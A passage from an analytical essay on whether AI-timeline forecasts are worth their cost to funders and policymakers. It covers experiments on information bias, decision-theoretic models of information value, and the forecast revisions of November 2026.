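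| Fee | Offered before choosing | Offered after saying what they would choose for each urn | Offered after choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 78% | 52% | 5% |
| $2 | 43% | 29% | 0% |
| $4 | 35% | 19% | 0% |

Each column describes a separate group of 21 to 23 students. Everyone in the first group chose box A when they played, so paying the fee did not help any of them win.

Confusion may explain some of the demand, since fewer students paid after working out what they would do in each case. But the groups were small, and the drop from 78% to 52% could be due to chance (p = .07). Simple curiosity doesn't explain the results in the last column, because a curious student should still want to know about the urn after choosing. One student reported paying "to give me confidence in my decision".

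Eliaz and Schotter model this by adding a value for confidence to the ordinary value of winning. In a simple version of their formula, a person with a chance p of being right has a satisfaction of p + p². Without the information, p is 0.8 and satisfaction is 1.44. With it, p is equally likely to be 1 or 0.6, and the average satisfaction is (2 + 0.96) / 2 = 1.48. The curve bends upwards because the person enjoys being nearly certain. The curve Ramsey used to show the value of evidence also bends upwards, but because the person can change their action.

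So a funder is most likely to pay for reassurance just before committing money. Making a plan for each possible answer may not prevent this, since about half of the second group still paid the lowest fee. But planning does seem to keep the wait for information from changing what people choose. When Bastardi and Shafir showed 34 people both versions of the CD player problem, 56% still waited for the repair bill, but only one person who would have bought the player knowing the bill from the start decided against it after waiting.

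### Curiosity, avoidance and underpayment

In many recent studies of curiosity, participants can ask for early news of a reward or punishment but can't change the outcome. Kobayashi and Ravaioli (2019) fitted a model to individual choices of this kind. Each person's results were consistent across gains and losses, which suggests that people have lasting differences in how much they enjoy or dread thinking about what is coming.

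Dread can also make people refuse useful information. In a 2017 review, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein use the term "information avoidance" for cases where people know that information is available and would decline it even if it were free. *The demand for and avoidance of information* suggests that knowing something affects people more than suspecting it, so they seek answers to questions they like thinking about and avoid answers to questions they don't.

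Suppose a forecast of short timelines would distress the director of the 40% funder as much as losing 3 units of payoff. The forecast has an even chance of being "short", so the expected distress is 1.5 units, slightly more than the 1.46 the forecast is worth. The director would turn the forecast down even if it were free, and the people the programmes are meant to help would bear the loss.

People can also undervalue information because they are too sure of themselves. In *Demand for information*, Hoffman (2011) asked experts in internet business to guess the prices of real domain names and the quality of real websites, then let them buy information to improve their guesses. The experts paid too little for it. The experiments don't show that people generally want too much information. An organisation could easily overpay for a reassuring forecast while neglecting a useful one.

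More information can also make people overconfident. Collins, in *Additional information*, cites an experiment in which people predicted basketball results less accurately when they saw team names as well as statistics. Collins adds that as people get more information, their confidence usually grows faster than their accuracy. Someone who reads a tenth report on AI timelines may feel much better informed but forecast no better than after the ninth.

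### Why organisations collect information they don't use

Martha Feldman and James March argued in "Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol" (1981) that organisations gather far more information than their decisions require: "They ask for reports and do not read them." Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) summarises their explanations for this.

Some of these reasons are practical. The people who collect information are often not the people who use it, and they may care more about volume than relevance. Managers know that others will judge their decisions in hindsight, so they try to cover every outcome a critic might later mention. Staff gather facts to support positions they already hold, and their colleagues learn to distrust what they are told.

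Feldman and March's main explanation is that information symbolises rational decision-making. Modern organisations are supposed to decide rationally, and gathering evidence lets them show that they have tried to, whether or not anyone used it. An agency might therefore commission a survey of AI experts after drafting its policy, when the results couldn't improve the draft but could help officials defend it.

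This account explains why organisations might keep buying reports they don't use, but it is hard to test in a particular case. An unused report could have been bought as a symbol, or a busy manager could have read the summary and found no reason to change anything.

### When information only looks useless

People who call information useless have usually considered only one decision. Bastardi and Shafir give the example of someone who will go fishing whether or not it rains. That person can still use a weather report to decide whether to take a coat. Similarly, a lab might do the same safety research on any timeline but use a forecast to decide the length of its office lease.

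Information can also help with decisions that nobody has foreseen. Feldman and March point out that organisations collect much of their data to monitor what is happening, and such data affects a decision only when something goes wrong. A yearly survey of AI timelines might leave plans unchanged for five years and then prompt a major change in the sixth. Judging the survey only by the first five years would underestimate its value.

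A forecast can help people coordinate, too. If a funder, a university and a regulator all plan around the same date, their programmes may fit together better, even if each would have been content with a different date. A forecast can also help an official who already favours a safety rule, and so learns nothing from a forecast that supports it, to persuade a minister. Such persuasion benefits the public only if the rule is good, and opponents may commission forecasts of their own.

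Reassurance is also a benefit. The students who paid 50 cents for confidence were spending their own money and may have got what they wanted. Reassurance is a weaker reason for a public agency to buy a report, because the officials who gain confidence from it are spending taxpayers' money.

These benefits make it harder to show that a forecast is worthless, but buyers should still have to justify them. A buyer who values a forecast for coordination can say who will use it and what they will do together. A buyer who wants one for unforeseen decisions could compare its cost with the cost of waiting to commission a forecast until it is needed.

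### Testing whether AI forecasts change plans

Most of these experiments had students make quick, often hypothetical choices, while people who use AI forecasts may spend months on a decision. The results therefore can't show how much of the demand for AI forecasts is wasteful. But they do suggest that people's eagerness to get or even pay for a forecast is poor evidence that it will improve their decisions. Some people in the field already complain that talk about timelines changes nobody's plans.

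Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment in which they told 2,440 American adults about different timelines for human-level AI (UC Merced, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). They conducted the survey in March 2024, and the earliest date they gave was 2026 (ScienceBlog, *Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*). People who read about rapid progress expected automation somewhat sooner, but their policy preferences hardly changed (UC Merced, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*). Across all the timelines combined, concern about unemployment rose modestly.

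This could mean that people's views on policy don't depend on timelines. But participants' beliefs about timelines barely moved either, so the experiment can't show what policies they would want if they really expected human-level AI within two years. Participants were also members of the public giving opinions, not officials or funders with a plan to revise.

Researchers can measure actions as well as opinions. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and automation, and recorded whether respondents signed online petitions. A study of professionals could examine budgets, job offers or draft rules instead.

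A direct test would recruit people with a real decision to make in the next few months and ask each of them to write down a plan. A random half would then receive a forecast, while the rest would receive it only after deciding. Everyone would state their plan again, and the researchers would later check what they did. The group that had to wait for the forecast would show how often plans change for other reasons.

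Some participants, also chosen at random, should write down beforehand what they would do after each possible forecast. Their answers would show whether the forecast could change their plans, and comparing the answers with what they later did would show whether they responded as they had expected. The other participants should skip this step, because planning for each forecast might prevent the misuse that Bastardi and Shafir found. To test for that misuse, the researchers could give some people the forecast at the start and let others choose to wait for it. If the same forecast changed more plans in the second group, waiting probably led people to give it more weight.

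The study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 10% of people change their plans without a forecast and 20% do so with one. Finding 400 AI funders and officials would be hard, so the researchers might have to follow several decisions by each person.

The funder who loses 0.58 also changes plans, so a change of plan would not prove that the forecast was worth having. Before anyone sees the forecast, participants should estimate how good each action would be under short and long timelines. The researchers could then calculate whether each participant's new plan was better by that participant's own estimates.

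## What people who use AI forecasts say and do

Funders, policy staff and AI developers have argued for years about whether timelines should affect their work. Their testimony helps identify which choices they think a forecast could change, but people can be wrong about their own reasons, and some of them make or fund forecasts for a living. Their actions after a forecast changed are harder to dispute, but may have had other causes.

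### The case that sharper timelines change little

One sceptic, who had worked in AI policy for about a decade, argued in 2022 that most of the necessary actions are the same on any reasonable timeline. These include assessing the risks of AI systems more rigorously, getting competent people into companies and governments, and starting serious regulation. The best actions would differ if AGI were one year away rather than a hundred, but the sceptic could recall few cases where a more confident forecast would have helped much.

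Advance warning had also been less useful than one might expect. The sceptic's team had been confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images between 2020 and 2022, and it did. But they still had to study each system's risks once it existed and alert people who had ignored the earlier predictions.

This testimony deserves some weight because the sceptic had also worked on forecasts and had no obvious reason to belittle them. But the sceptic wrote when AGI within a year seemed an extreme case, and by late 2026 some forecasters thought something close to it was quite likely.

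In 2025 an AI safety researcher claimed that moving the median date for AGI from 15 years away to 6 makes little difference to what people should do, but that raising the probability of fully automated AI research within three years from 20% to 50% could matter a great deal. These two changes are more similar than they sound. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, a 15-year median implies a 13% chance within three years, and a 6-year median implies 29%. On the same assumption, a rise from 20% to 50% is equivalent to moving the median from about nine years to three.

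Whether the median matters depends on how long a plan takes to pay off. On the same assumption, a two-year project has a 91% chance of finishing before AGI with the 15-year median and a 79% chance with the 6-year median. For a ten-year project, the chances are 63% and 31%. Someone who mostly does two-year projects can therefore correctly say that timelines hardly affect their work, while a funder of doctoral programmes might have to reconsider half its budget.

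A campaigner for an indefinite pause in AI development goes further and argues that a plan that changes with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing. The campaigner has seen people abandon projects that might have done the most good around 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turned out to be worse. These people had ignored the good the original projects would have done before 2029 and the chance that AI would arrive later than the median forecast.

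Others reply that many of the people who will make the most important decisions don't yet expect powerful AI soon, and that detailed forecasts have helped persuade some of them. The campaigner thinks forecasts cause panic and lead people to quibble about dates. This part of the dispute is about using forecasts to persuade others, so it could continue even if everyone agreed that a better forecast wouldn't change their own plans.

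### Very large grants and slow projects

One objection to the sceptic's 2022 argument concerned grants large enough to use up most of a funder's money, such as paying for a preferred AI lab's computing power. If a grant helps only when AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of AGI by then doubles the most a funder should pay. The sceptic agreed that this was a prominent counterexample and that it justified some further work on timelines, but doubted that the case for supporting a lab depended on timelines as much as it seemed to.

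Another objection was that timelines reduce the value of any long-term project. A technology that takes 30 years to have an effect is worth less than half as much if the median date for AGI is 20 years away.

Some funders seem to reason this way. A supporter of research into genetic ways of raising human intelligence reports that several funders have turned the work down because they think AGI is coming too soon. A 20-year project of this kind would keep 10% of its expected value if AGI had a 90% chance of arriving first, and 60% if that chance were 40%. That sixfold difference could easily reverse a grant decision. But this is the supporter's account, and the funders may be using timelines as a polite excuse for refusing controversial research.

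If a slow project is worthless when AI arrives before it is finished, and the probability of that is P, the project is worth choosing over a quick alternative only if finishing it would be at least 1 / (1 − P) times as valuable.

| Chance that AI arrives first | Value the slow project keeps | How many times better it must be |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
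| 80% | 20% | 5 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 |

The table leaves out leverage, which Levin and Forethought both tried to estimate. Extra leverage on short timelines would raise every figure in the last column.

### Planning on the whole distribution

In an essay for Forethought, Ord recommends planning for the full range of possible dates instead of the most likely one. He argues that uncertainty doesn't allow people to pick whichever plausible date they prefer. He compares people who do this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

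Ord applied the same reasoning to writing a book. A book needs about five years to have a real impact, and Ord used to think there was too little time left for another one. But Ord now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so the book would keep about 80% of its value, as in the top row of the table. Kokotajlo's median date at the time was 2030, so by that forecast the book would keep at most about half its value. Even then it would be worth writing if it were more than twice as good as the alternative, and Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

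Ord guesses that when the option that would otherwise be best takes five to ten years to pay off, people should still choose it about half the time after considering AI timelines. The other half of the time, a forecast could change the decision, so Ord's argument is consistent with forecasts having considerable value to people choosing between fast and slow projects.

Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for AI arriving early. But people already working on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging against early arrival to betting on it. Ord thinks they should support more slow projects, such as founding research fields and training students.

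Long timelines also affect which fast projects make sense. By 2035, the leading companies and governments may be different, and public feeling about AI may be much stronger. Ord therefore advises people who take long timelines seriously to rely less on plans tailored to today's politics and to spend less time following daily AI news.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan also allows for uncertainty about when very capable AI will arrive. It treats arrival by 2030 as plausible and concentrates on safeguards that developers could quickly add to their existing methods. A forecast that moved the median from 2032 to 2036 would probably not change this plan. But if AGI before 2040 were almost impossible, slower and more fundamental research would look better, so the plan does depend on a view about timelines. A published plan is only evidence of what the company intends, and its budgets might differ.

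In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that governments should match each policy to the evidence it needs. They recommend that investment in innovation continue whatever the timeline, while changes to workforce policy can wait for observed effects on jobs. They also want officials to decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research.

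Agreeing on triggers early would make it easier to see whether evidence had changed a plan. It might also reduce the temptation to give a report extra weight just because people had waited for it. But someone would have to measure the triggers, and the second one depends on data that AI companies hold.

### The forecasts of November 2026

When a prominent forecast changes sharply, we can check whether people's plans change too. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply revised its forecast on 10 November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones: AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks.

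Three months earlier, even the forecaster with the shortest timelines gave the first milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give the second milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The main evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. The chance of a figure that high by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their earlier model.

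They then estimated the date of the first milestone in several ways:

- Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
- Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7 figure gives a median of February 2027.

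These dates are fairly close together, but several of the methods rely on evidence from the same company, so an error in that evidence could affect most of them.

The group's forecasts had already moved several times. A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do almost any remote job was 2027, and he then moved it later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that his median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, so anyone who had planned around the late-2029 date would have needed a new plan within three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines "haven't changed much" and that they felt somewhat more confident.

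One defence of timelines research is that it produces models people can update quickly when new facts arrive. The November forecast partly supports this, because the group turned METR's findings into new dates within days. However, the group couldn't firmly conclude why its earlier model's predictions had been so far off.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, says people are revising their timelines too fast. METR's report gives evidence about the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines expect the delay to come after that, when AI has to collect data in other fields, which the report doesn't cover. A funder whose decision depends on a later milestone should therefore react less to the report than one whose decision depends on the automation of AI research.

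In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of the first milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz also thinks many people were correcting an earlier mistake, because AI companies had already described how quickly their research was speeding up. If so, METR's report was worth much more to people who had distrusted the companies than to those who had believed them.

### Whose plans changed

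The AI Futures Project's recommendations changed less than its forecasts. In early August, when its timelines were almost stable, its members were already publishing proposals for slowing AI development in the United States. In its November update, the group called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development. The new dates seem to have made its advice more urgent without changing its direction.

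The group's later argument doesn't depend mainly on dates. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by talks with China, because learning to align superintelligent AI is likely to take many years, far longer than the American lead. Amodei believes that safe development is possible and rejects a pause, but says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". By his account, evidence that AI cannot be built safely would therefore change what Anthropic does.

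In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and that this delay could grow over time.

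These steps are concrete actions that involve real sacrifice, but outside forecasts probably didn't cause them. Amodei had already called for slower AI development in September. Anthropic also had the data behind METR's assessment before METR did, so it could learn little about its own progress from a forecast based on that assessment. The forecast might still have influenced the company indirectly, by increasing pressure from staff or the public.

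Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that some people in AI safety have given up on legislation because they think it will come too late. This is the clearest change of plan attributed to shorter timelines, and it may have been a mistake. They quote the journalist Kelsey Piper, who has seen people in the San Francisco Bay Area give up on international treaties for the same reason. That leaves those people trying to persuade AI companies to slow down voluntarily, which Piper considers a terrible plan.

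Even by the AI Futures Project's forecasts, a law that takes effect at the end of 2027 has a 35–65% chance of coming before AI that outperforms top experts. It would therefore be worth pursuing if it were about 1.5 to 3 times as useful as the best faster option. Mowshowitz recommends a stricter test, under which a good plan must work if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and have a fallback if it doesn't. A plan that gave up on legislation altogether would lack that fallback.

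Hashim and colleagues think American states could act faster than Congress. A report for California's governor recommends letting the state limit AI self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns, and the governor-elect has promised to start work on its recommendations in January. The report appeared soon after METR's assessment, but the governor almost certainly commissioned it earlier. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. His testimony is evidence that forecasters can get lawmakers' attention, but not that their predicted dates have changed any votes.

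Some funders are asking about other uncertainties. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists questions written for a strategy meeting in October, before the new forecasts. The first question is how likely leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Many AI safety donors hold much of their wealth in AI, so a crash would shrink their budgets. It would probably also mean that AI was progressing more slowly, and one commenter on the list suggested that money might then be worth less to AI safety. A funder deciding how fast to spend would need to consider both effects, but a forecast of when AGI will arrive covers only one of them.

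Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, writes that almost all discussions of AI safety in San Francisco are about whether AI will soon start improving itself rapidly. Smith increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion to have.

### Whether forecasting has earned its funding

If forecasts rarely change plans, donors may be paying too much for them. In 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold urged effective altruists, who try to direct donations to where they do the most good, to stop funding forecasting. The critic estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it, and knew of no result comparable to the hens moved out of cages or the malaria deaths prevented by work on other causes. The critic also suspected that forecasting feels productive mainly because it is an enjoyable game, a complaint similar to what psychologists call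 information bias.

The Forecasting Research Institute, one of the largest recipients, replied that much of its influence is confidential. It says its work has informed AI companies' policies on the safeguards that more capable models need, and that it has advised senior US national security officials. It has shared more details with its funders.

The best public example of forecasting results helping a funder decide what to pay for comes from the institute's 2022 tournament. Forecasters expected AI to reach the top of most existing tests within a few years, and progress on those tests didn't explain why people disagreed about AI's effects, so some questions were not very informative. The funder Coefficient Giving later cited the tournament when it invited proposals for better tests, and the institute says it was told that the results played a part.

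Outsiders can't check the confidential cases, just as readers of METR's report couldn't check the redacted evidence. The institute has an interest in reporting success. The critic's testimony is more credible because the critic would have gained status if forecasting had proved useful, but the critic might not know about confidential work.

Some people worry that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk could have led companies to adopt weaker safety policies. The institute answers that its work in this area has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree.

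A researcher sympathetic to forecasting suggested collecting the confidential cases and estimating how much of each organisation's spending depends on forecasts and how much the forecasts change it. For example, if forecasts informed 1% of $100 billion in spending, they would need to make that $1 billion 10% more valuable to repay $100 million spent on forecasting. The researcher knew of interested organisations that together spend more than this each year, but expected most of them to do nothing substantial with the forecasts.

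The institute also says that forecasts of what a policy would achieve usually help decision-makers most. Sarma and colleagues give a similar reason why officials have underused forecasts. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't help an official judge whether a particular action would make it less likely.

### A fund that offered prizes for changing its mind

In 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable fund backed by Bankman-Fried's company FTX, published its own probabilities and offered large prizes for work that changed them enough. The table gives the terms for two of its estimates.

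| Claim | Fund's estimate | $500,000 if moved to | $1.5 million if moved to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | below 10% or above 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Loss of control over AGI causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | below 7% or above 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

The fund was willing to pay for a large change of mind, and the wide ranges suggest that it saw less value in small refinements. This fits Cook's finding that small changes in timelines are worth little to a funder.

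But the prizes depended on how far an essay moved the fund's estimates, not on whether it changed the fund's grants. An essay that lowered the fund's estimate of catastrophe from 15% to 6% would have won $500,000 even if the fund then made the same grants. Lowering the estimate only to 12% would have won nothing under these terms, even if that was enough to change the fund's decision on a major grant.

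FTX's collapse ended the competition, so nobody knows whether a winning entry would have changed the fund's grants. A future funder could test this by publishing a grant decision it is about to make and the probability at which it would choose differently, then offering a prize for evidence that reverses the decision.

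## Comparing timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty

A funder that can pay for only one study must choose between studying timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. The value of each study depends on what the funder could do with the answer, how reliable the answer would be, and how closely the three unknowns are related. An invented model with three possible actions can show each effect.

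### Three unknowns and three actions

Suppose timelines are equally likely to be short or long, takeoff fast or slow, and alignment easy or hard, and that the three are independent. The funder can pay for technical safety work on AI models, capacity building (training people and founding institutions), or efforts to get companies and governments to agree to a coordinated slowdown. Each action has an average payoff, and its payoff in a particular state of the world can be higher or lower than that average.

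| | Average | Timelines short / long | Takeoff fast / slow | Alignment easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 6 | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | +1 / −1 |
| Capacity building | 5.5 | −2 / +2 | −0.5 / +0.5 | no effect |
| Coordinated slowdown | 5 | no effect | +1 / −1 | −4 / +4 |

Capacity building takes time to produce results. A slowdown is very useful if alignment is hard, but if alignment is easy it mostly delays the benefits of AI. Without further information, the funder should choose technical work, which has an expected payoff of 6.

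The next table gives the best action after each answer, and the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) for each unknown.

| Unknown | Best action after each answer | Average payoff | EVPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | Easy: technical work (7). Hard: slowdown (9) | 8 | 2.0 |
| Timelines | Short: technical work (7). Long: capacity building (7.5) | 7.25 | 1.25 |
| Takeoff speed | Slow: technical work (7). Fast: slowdown (6) | 6.5 | 0.5 |

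Learning all three is worth 2.375, well below the sum of the separate values (3.75). Takeoff speed adds nothing for a funder who already knows either of the other two. For example, technical work is best if alignment is easy and the slowdown is best if it is hard, regardless of takeoff speed. Timelines add only 0.375 for a funder who knows how hard alignment is, because they affect the choice only when alignment is easy.

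### The ranking depends on the available actions

For many funders, at least one of the three actions is not an option. A charity might have rules against political work, and another funder might have nobody to run a training programme. Removing an action can reverse the ranking even if every probability stays the same.

| Available actions | Difficulty | Timelines | Takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|---|
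| All three | 2.0 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| No slowdown | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| No capacity building | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No technical work | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Without the slowdown, a funder who learns that alignment is hard can only move from technical work to capacity building, for a gain of 0.5. Learning about timelines has no value without capacity building, because no other action does especially well on long timelines.

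The option to seek a slowdown may explain an apparent conflict with Cook's spending model, in which accurate timelines mattered most when alignment was hard. In the three-action model, knowing the timeline is worth 0.75 to a funder who knows that alignment is easy. It is worth nothing to one who knows that alignment is hard, because that funder will seek a slowdown on any timeline. Cook's funder could not seek a slowdown. If we remove that option from the three-action model, knowing the timeline is worth 0.75 when alignment is easy and 1.25 when it is hard, so it matters more when alignment is hard, as in Cook's model.

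The ranking also depends on how much a slowdown's payoff varies with alignment difficulty. If difficulty raised or lowered the payoff by 2 instead of 4, the EVPPI of difficulty would be 1.0, below that of timelines. The two EVPPIs would be equal at 2.5. Two funders who agree on every probability could therefore still want different studies, because one thinks a slowdown would do little good even if alignment were hard.

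Opinions of an AI company can depend on alignment difficulty in the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that Anthropic looks very good to someone who thinks the safety problems are hard but solvable with its methods, while the situation looks grim for everyone to someone who thinks the problems go well beyond those methods. A person deciding whether to work there would learn more from evidence about alignment difficulty than from a new forecast of when advanced AI will arrive.

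### When weak evidence is worth nothing

Nobody can get perfect information about any of these unknowns. The table shows the expected value of sample information (EVSI) for a signal that gives the right answer with the stated probability, whichever state is true. All three actions are available.

| Accuracy | Difficulty | Timelines | Takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 |
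| 80% | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

If a 60%-accurate test indicates that alignment is hard, technical work and the slowdown both have an expected payoff of exactly 5.8. The funder gains nothing by switching, so the test is worth zero, while an 80%-accurate timeline forecast is worth 0.65. Studying timelines is then the better choice, even though alignment difficulty has the highest EVPPI. A difficulty test would need to be about 73% accurate to match the timeline forecast.

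Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984, in a seemingly general model, that a small amount of information has a marginal value of zero (Chade and Schlee, 2000, *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*). Free information never has negative value, so if more of it is useful, its value must rise at an increasing rate over some range. Whitmeyer (2024) illustrates this in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* with a choice among a limited number of actions. Each action is best for some set of beliefs, and a small change in belief usually leaves the same action best.

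The result also holds without such a sharp boundary. If a funder can adjust its plan smoothly, a slight change in belief leads to a slight change of plan, and the gain is roughly proportional to the square of the change in belief. Doubling a very small change in belief therefore makes it about four times as valuable, but still worth very little.

Because of these increasing returns, a funder who judges studies one at a time can reject studies that are worth buying together. Suppose each 60%-accurate test of difficulty costs 0.1. One test is worth nothing, so buying it loses 0.1. But if the funder buys two and both indicate that alignment is hard, the probability that it is hard rises to 69%, which is enough to justify a slowdown. The pair is worth 0.24, for a net gain of 0.04. These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent; two tests that miss the same kind of deception would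 be little better than one.

Radner and Stiglitz's result has exceptions. They assumed a finite number of states and signals, and *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives more general conditions for the same pattern. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition that depends only on how the signals relate to the states, not on the decision-maker's preferences. When that condition fails, even the first small amount of information is worth having for at least one decision.

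Evidence that is occasionally decisive is such an exception. Suppose a study has a 20% chance of settling whether alignment is hard and otherwise reveals nothing. A funder who guessed at random whenever the study revealed nothing would be right 60% of the time, the same as with the weak test. But this study is worth 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4, because the funder knows when the study has settled the question. Whitmeyer similarly finds that one natural way of measuring the amount of information gives diminishing returns throughout, while another almost never does. A funder may do better with a study that will probably find nothing than with one that will certainly shift opinion slightly.

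### How news about one unknown informs another

The three unknowns are unlikely to be independent. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, powerful AI will arrive sooner and also improve faster afterwards, so short timelines tend to go with fast takeoff. Suppose short and long timelines are equally likely, and takeoff has an 80% chance of being fast if timelines are short and 20% if they are long. An 80%-accurate forecast of short timelines then also raises the probability of fast takeoff, from 50% to 68%.

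| Connection between the unknowns | Difficulty | Timelines | Takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Short timelines usually mean fast takeoff | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Fast takeoff usually means hard alignment | 2.6 | 1.25 | 2.0 |

The first connection, between short timelines and fast takeoff, makes learning about timelines worth slightly less and learning takeoff speed worth slightly more. Learning about timelines loses value because short timelines favour technical work, while the fast takeoff that usually comes with them counts against it. The gain for takeoff speed is clearer when the slowdown option is removed. In that case, learning takeoff speed is worth nothing without the connection and 0.4 with it, entirely because takeoff speed is evidence about timelines.

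Timelines and takeoff could also be connected in the opposite way, depending on what a forecaster learns. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* models AI systems that automate part of the economy, including part of AI research, before AGI arrives. Its best guess is that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as training AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. If this gap were smaller and AGI's requirements stayed the same, takeoff would be faster, but AGI would arrive later because partly capable systems would have less time to speed up AI research. A forecaster who learns that the gap is small should therefore expect a fast takeoff and somewhat longer timelines.

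A link between takeoff speed and alignment difficulty matters much more in this model. The last row of the table assumes an 80% chance that alignment is hard if takeoff is fast, and 20% if it is slow. Information about takeoff speed is then worth 2.0, four times as much as before and more than information about timelines. There is good reason to expect some link. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* sorts the problem into ten levels of difficulty, and the hardest include cases where AI gains abilities so suddenly that methods tested on weaker systems stop working.

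Some people's views on all three are correlated. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, predicted in November 2026 that progress would soon be very rapid and that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. The model's slowdown has its highest payoff, 10, under this same combination of short timelines, fast takeoff and hard alignment.

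### What forecasters can learn about timelines

An advantage of timeline forecasts is that forecasters can soon check parts of them against events. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their group's earlier scenario and found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later added that it was nearer 75%, based on preliminary data up to July.

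The original scenario shows AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By the same arithmetic, at 75% it would end around late 2028. The pace estimate also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them into categories gave 58–66%, while treating them individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo think the individual average is a worse guide.

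Even a forecast based on measurements requires judgement about what the measurements imply. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their timelines partly because the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo lowered the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length AI would need to reach before it could automate coding, from three years of work to one, because a new model seemed so impressive. At one doubling every four months, the shorter task length alone brings the date of automated coding forward by about six months. By August, Lifland and colleagues said it was unclear whether any finite task length would be enough to automate coding, and they began using revenue and the speed-up in coding as well.

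How useful further forecasts are also depends on what people already believe. Suppose the funder with three actions accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecasts and now gives short timelines an 80% probability. Perfect knowledge of timelines is then worth 0.5 instead of 1.25. A forecast of "long" from an 80%-accurate source would only bring the funder back to even odds, where technical work is still best, so that forecast is worth nothing. An 80%-accurate test of alignment difficulty would still be worth 0.7.

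### What can be measured about takeoff speed

Evidence about AI's effect on research has improved quickly. Early in 2026, much of it came from staff surveys. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence about what the model could not do.

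By November METR had much better access, but it still estimated Anthropic's speed-up at anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, a wide range for a quantity that is supposed to compound. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to read it. So more access would not have settled the question.

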